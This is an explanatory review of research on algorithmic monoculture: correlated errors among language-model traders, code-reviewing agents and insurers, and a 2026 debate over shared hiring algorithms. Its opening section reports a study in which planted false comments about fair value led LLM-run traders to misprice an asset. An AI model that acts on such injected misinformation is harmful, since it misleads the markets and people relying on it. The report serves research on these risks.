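**Financial markets.** Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied language models as traders. They divided each trade into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder that includes reactions to trends and news. Unrelated remainders cancel out when there are many traders, but shared ones do not. If σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average over *N* traders is:

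*(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²*

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. An unlimited number of traders would therefore remove only about half the variance of a single trader.

More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. But the seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The result also depends on the choice of null model. The researchers subtracted only the response to the price gap, although the scenarios also varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Models that reacted sensibly to the same trend would therefore count as correlated.

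Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation mixed traders that bought and sold at random with traders run by a single language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model). When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose, so acting alike helped the market.

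The effect reversed when every trader received eight comments in each round falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language-model traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. Ross and colleagues argue that mixing models from different vendors would not remove this risk, because all the traders would read the same comments, but they did not test a mixed market. They also had no human traders for comparison.

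*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that write and review code. In each group, one agent wrote a program and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability, over five rounds. The researchers ran this on 280 programming tasks with nine models and checked the programs with a tool that finds security flaws. Review reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to 50%. But among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round, including ones that let an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another site or insert false entries in a program's logs.

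Many of the growing flaws were the same across models, and they persisted when one company's model wrote the code and another's reviewed it. Ganesh and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the same flaw in many unrelated programs. They did not compare the overlap with a null model, so the shared flaws may partly reflect the chosen tasks or mistakes that human programmers also make, though an attacker could reuse the exploit in either case.

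Working together can also make the agents more alike. Over the five rounds, the variance of the reviewers' scores fell by about half or more in most settings, so a panel of agents may offer fewer independent opinions at the end than at the start. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that this is hard to notice because when similar agents all fail, the result can look exactly like genuine agreement.

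So far, the case that insurers risk joint failure rests on argument rather than experiment. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, considers insurers that use the same foundation model to interpret photographs, maps or claim documents. If the model misreads a type of building, all of them may misprice those buildings. If the provider corrects an estimate of flood risk, many insurers may cut back cover in the same region at once. An outage could delay claims at several companies.

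A second vendor may not help, because its product may run on the same underlying model. Blier-Wong recommends that insurers trace which model each product depends on and keep a fallback that uses only conventional data, such as a building's age and construction. Insurers differ in the properties they cover and in how they adapt a model, so the same error may cost them different amounts. To measure the added risk, Blier-Wong proposes comparing a shared model with separately trained ones while holding the insurers' data, their properties and the simulated storms fixed, then repeating the comparison after each insurer has adapted the shared model to its own claims.

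## Whether monoculture is harmful: the 2026 dispute

In an April 2026 paper mostly about hiring, Brian Hedden, a philosopher at MIT, and Raghavan argued that when many firms make the same mistakes, people would not necessarily be better off if the firms made different ones. They concluded that the best-known objection to monoculture, systemic exclusion, fails, but that objections about lost information have some force. A month later, Creel and four colleagues published the first large study of real hiring algorithms, which found that one vendor's software turned people down everywhere more often than would be expected by chance. Creel and Raghavan each commented on the other's paper.

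### A fixed number of jobs

Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms. If every firm fills its post, ten people end up without work, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. Hedden and Raghavan assume that algorithms rank every candidate and make the whole hiring decision. They reason that if this extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. If each firm instead hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work under polyculture, but only because there would then be more jobs.

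Their smallest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that take turns hiring one person each. Every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C is not hired in the two where C is last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is not hired if the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, or if the first hires B and the second prefers A to C. The first firm ranks A top in two of its six rankings, and the second ranks B above C in three of its six, so the first case covers six pairs. The second case also covers six, by the same count. C is therefore not hired in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking.

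Random rankings are a convenient assumption, since critics worry about algorithms whose errors are not random. Hedden and Raghavan point out that 90 algorithms could shut out a whole social group, as a single biased algorithm could, even if they did not all have the same bias. Under polyculture, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone who comes second on all 90 lists gets nothing if each firm has a different first choice.

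Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for a group therefore depends on the algorithms. If every algorithm puts some group, not necessarily the same one, at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group and polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these models is obviously more realistic than the others, so this part of their argument doesn't settle which system is riskier.

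They also consider whether fairness requires giving everyone some chance of a job. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have unequal claims to something, their chances of getting it should be proportional to those claims. Even on that view, a system without randomness may be fairer. If two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

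### Whether human consideration matters

In an unpublished manuscript, Creel looks at an earlier stage of hiring. Many firms use algorithms only to screen applications, and a recruiter then reads the ones that pass. If all the firms share a screening algorithm, some applicants will not reach a recruiter at any firm. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel counts people as having had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them.

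The moral argument draws on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an arrangement is wrong if those it affects could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She argues that such an alternative exists, because each firm could add some randomness to its screening. The manuscript takes no position on whether human consideration is good in itself.

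Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants had a chance while they were preparing their applications, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. They concede that passing a screen can help even those who don't get the job, by encouraging them or giving them practice at interviews. But the benefit is often small, especially for people who never learn that they passed, so they judge a system by who ends up employed.

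The sports comparison works best when applicants can improve their chances between applications. Hedden and Raghavan reply to the objection that monoculture removes that opportunity by saying it targets a caricature, an algorithm that considers only things people can't change. The vendor in the hiring study came fairly close to this caricature, at least for most of a year, because applicants could take its tests only once every 330 days and all its models used the same results.

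### Rejection everywhere in real data

That vendor is pymetrics. Applicants play its online games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance and focus, and a model for each position then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, uses records of 4 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers. The applications date from 2018 to 2022, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), so the study provides little evidence about screening by today's language models.

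Bommasani, Bana and colleagues counted how often people were unsuccessful at every position they tried. They compared this with the rate to expect if each position kept its own rejection rate but decided independently. They then did the same for an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies:

| | Applications per person | Number of people | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
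|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | 4 | 35,712 | about 6% | 10% |
| pymetrics | 10 | 522 | about 0.1% | 4% |
| 108 companies | 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 108 companies | 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

The two expected rates for pymetrics are rough calculations, not the researchers' own figures, and assume that every position recommends half its applicants, which is close to the average. Using each position's actual rate, the researchers found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independence predicts, however many applications they had sent. In the older experiment, independence predicted the results well. But the 4% who failed at all ten positions are only about 20 people, and 84% of applicants applied just once.

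Some employers shared the same model, but few people applied to two such employers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, therefore overgeneralizes in reporting that someone who applies to two pymetrics clients gets the same score twice. More often, the two employers used different models that weighed the same game results in similar ways.

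It is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from relying on one vendor. Employers that share no vendor would still tend to reject the same weaker applicants, just as unrelated language models all miss the hardest questions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. Their comparison with the older experiment doesn't solve this problem, because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in quality to agree on. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence.

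Applying more widely would have helped applicants avoid rejection everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and all 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

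The study also found racial disparities that overall averages had hidden. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Across all positions, pymetrics passed this test, recommending about 53% of Black and Asian applicants and 58% of white applicants. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications. If pymetrics had recommended every group at the highest group's rate for those positions, it would have recommended about 40,800 more of these applications.

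These disparities can't be attributed to monoculture without a comparison to hiring through many vendors. Finding them lends some support to Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that discrimination is easier to detect when one algorithm makes the decisions, since a single vendor's records let researchers check 156 employers at once. But the vendor, pymetrics, had missed the disparities in its own audits, which pooled all the positions, and the researchers could find them only because pymetrics agreed to share its data.

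### Why both can be right

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues measured who passed a screen, whereas Hedden and Raghavan reason about who ends up with a job. In an example that comes from neither paper, four people apply to two firms with one job each, and each firm's software screens out two applicants at random. If the firms share the software, two people are screened out by both firms and never reach a human reader. If the firms use separate software, this happens to only one person on average. Two of the four applicants get jobs in either case.

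The researchers wrote in a summary of their study, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), that AI hiring tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". That goes further than their data, which don't include final hiring decisions, but they argue plausibly that an employer is very likely to reject someone the software doesn't recommend.

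Even if the number of people without work stays the same, it matters whether they are the same people each time. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment damages people's health and finances and makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan answer that polyculture can also leave the same people out year after year. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again, whereas reversing a shared ranking would have left out a different person. The example shows that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover among the unemployed, but nobody has measured whether monoculture or polyculture produces more of it in a real labour market.

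### What separate judgments add

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that monoculture wastes information. The loss was small in the 2021 model of two firms and one ranking, but Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found a much larger one in a 2024 matching model. Their market has many firms with equal numbers of jobs, more candidates than jobs, and candidates whose preferences among firms vary at random. An algorithm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus random noise.

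Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no firm and candidate would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model, this happens when every firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above the same cutoff and candidates take the offer they like best. Each candidate has a single score under monoculture but a different score at every firm under polyculture, where a candidate gets a job if their highest score clears the cutoff.

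With enough firms, nearly every candidate gets lucky somewhere, and to about the same extent. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the luckiest of 100 scores is inflated by about 2.5 on average, and that inflation varies between candidates with a standard deviation of only about 0.43. True value therefore has more influence on who gets hired. Peng and Garg proved that if extreme errors are rare, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring under polyculture approaches random selection.

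Successful candidates do better under monoculture in this model, because anyone with one offer has an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. Polyculture rewards those who send more applications, and Hedden and Raghavan note that these tend to be wealthier people.

They also doubt that real polycultures pool information this well. Peng and Garg assume independent errors, but human managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Their model also requires every firm under monoculture to use the shared ranking. When firms can choose their tools, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos's bound of 2 on the price of anarchy applies, which means that at most half the possible welfare is lost. Hedden and Raghavan infer that the option of sharing does only modest harm, since a firm gains by finding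 good candidates its rivals overlook. Losing half would not be modest, though they add that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

### Pooling the judgments first

A shared algorithm can also combine the judgments of many different algorithms, which is called an ensemble monoculture. It could reproduce Peng and Garg's polyculture by giving each candidate their highest score from any firm, but averaging the scores usually works better. With 100 scores and the same bell-curve noise, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.1, compared with 0.43 for taking the highest score.

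Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and estimates with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version firms hired in turn, and in the other they made offers simultaneously. In every case, firms hired the best people under ensemble monoculture. They did nearly as well under polyculture and somewhat worse under ordinary monoculture. Their settings imply (by a calculation that isn't theirs) that hiring on one shared estimate would achieve 89% of the largest possible gain over the average candidate, and hiring on the pooled estimates of ten firms would achieve 99%.

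In these simulations, ordinary monoculture had only one estimate of each candidate, while ensemble monoculture and polyculture had one per firm, so much of ordinary monoculture's disadvantage came from having less information. Ensemble monoculture beat polyculture because it used all the estimates in every hiring decision. But averaging removes only the errors that the algorithms don't share. Combining 15 small language models, for instance, did not reduce their common bias.

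Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms could easily build such an ensemble. If one firm gives personality tests and another searches social media, a central developer would have to do both, perhaps for little extra accuracy. To replace the judgment of human hiring managers, the developer would need to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### Too little exploration

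Critics had barely developed the objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling. If the first few recruiters scroll past a profile on a hiring platform, the platform may rank that person lower and stop showing the profile, so nobody finds out whether the low ranking was a mistake.

Their model has two options, each with an unknown probability of success. People arrive one at a time and choose the option with the better average so far. Everyone knows the results of a small initial sample. Under monoculture, they also see all later results. Under polyculture, people belong to *k* separate groups and see only their own group's later results. Society fails to learn if, at the end, the combined results make the worse option look at least as good as the better one.

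Suppose, for illustration, that the initial sample is one trial of each option, and the better option fails while the worse one succeeds. The better option's average is then zero, while the worse option's average may fall but can never reach zero, so nobody tries the better option again.

Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to fail than polyculture. Each group eventually settles on one option for good. Let *w* be the probability, given the initial sample, that a group settles on the worse one. Monoculture has only one group, so its long-run probability of failure is *w*. Under polyculture, if the groups settle on different options, results accumulate for both and show which is better. Society can therefore fail in the long run only if all *k* groups settle on the worse option, which has probability *w^k*. If *w* is 20%, three groups reduce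 the risk to 0.8%. Separate groups don't help when the initial sample already decides the outcome, as in the illustration, but there are always some samples that don't decide it.

Success here means only that someone who could see all the results would identify the better option. A group that has settled on the worse option keeps using it, so polyculture may produce knowledge that doesn't benefit everyone.

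Several things can reduce the problem in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they expect to be worse, to learn about them. Differences in taste or a few people willing to take risks can also produce enough exploration. An algorithm could also favour candidates about whom little is known. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of one large company's data in which this approach selected a more demographically diverse group. But they worry that users won't accept worse recommendations today so that others can have better ones later.

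The theorem doesn't cover hiring, where two firms can't employ the same person and most have to settle for lower-ranked candidates. Hedden and Raghavan therefore simulated firms choosing among 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds. Polyculture still beat ordinary monoculture, both in the quality of the people hired and in how well the combined results identified the best candidates. Firms hired better people under ensemble monoculture than under polyculture, and the combined results identified the best candidates about equally well. All firms in the simulation learned how every hire had performed, which real employers rarely disclose.

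### Beyond hiring

Hedden told Zewe (2026), in *The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details*, that monoculture is hard to judge in general because its effects vary with the domain and the algorithm's accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan's paper is theoretical, and they acknowledge that real firms hire at different times and that candidates apply to only some of them. Searches may also fail if too many firms pursue the same people, and monoculture could then leave more jobs unfilled. They call for studies of real markets that move towards or away from monoculture.

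Their answer to the exclusion objection assumes that the number of jobs is roughly fixed and that each person takes only one. They think lending and college admissions are similar enough to hiring for the same reasoning to apply. It applies less well to lending, since a lender that finds few applicants creditworthy can put its money elsewhere.

Film awards work differently because every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Competition might limit this, since few people would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Drug companies have a similar reason not to pursue the same compound, because only one can patent it. Rivals in Raghavan's model of generative AI also lose by giving the same answer.

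Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so a diagnostic error that every hospital shares can increase the number of people harmed.
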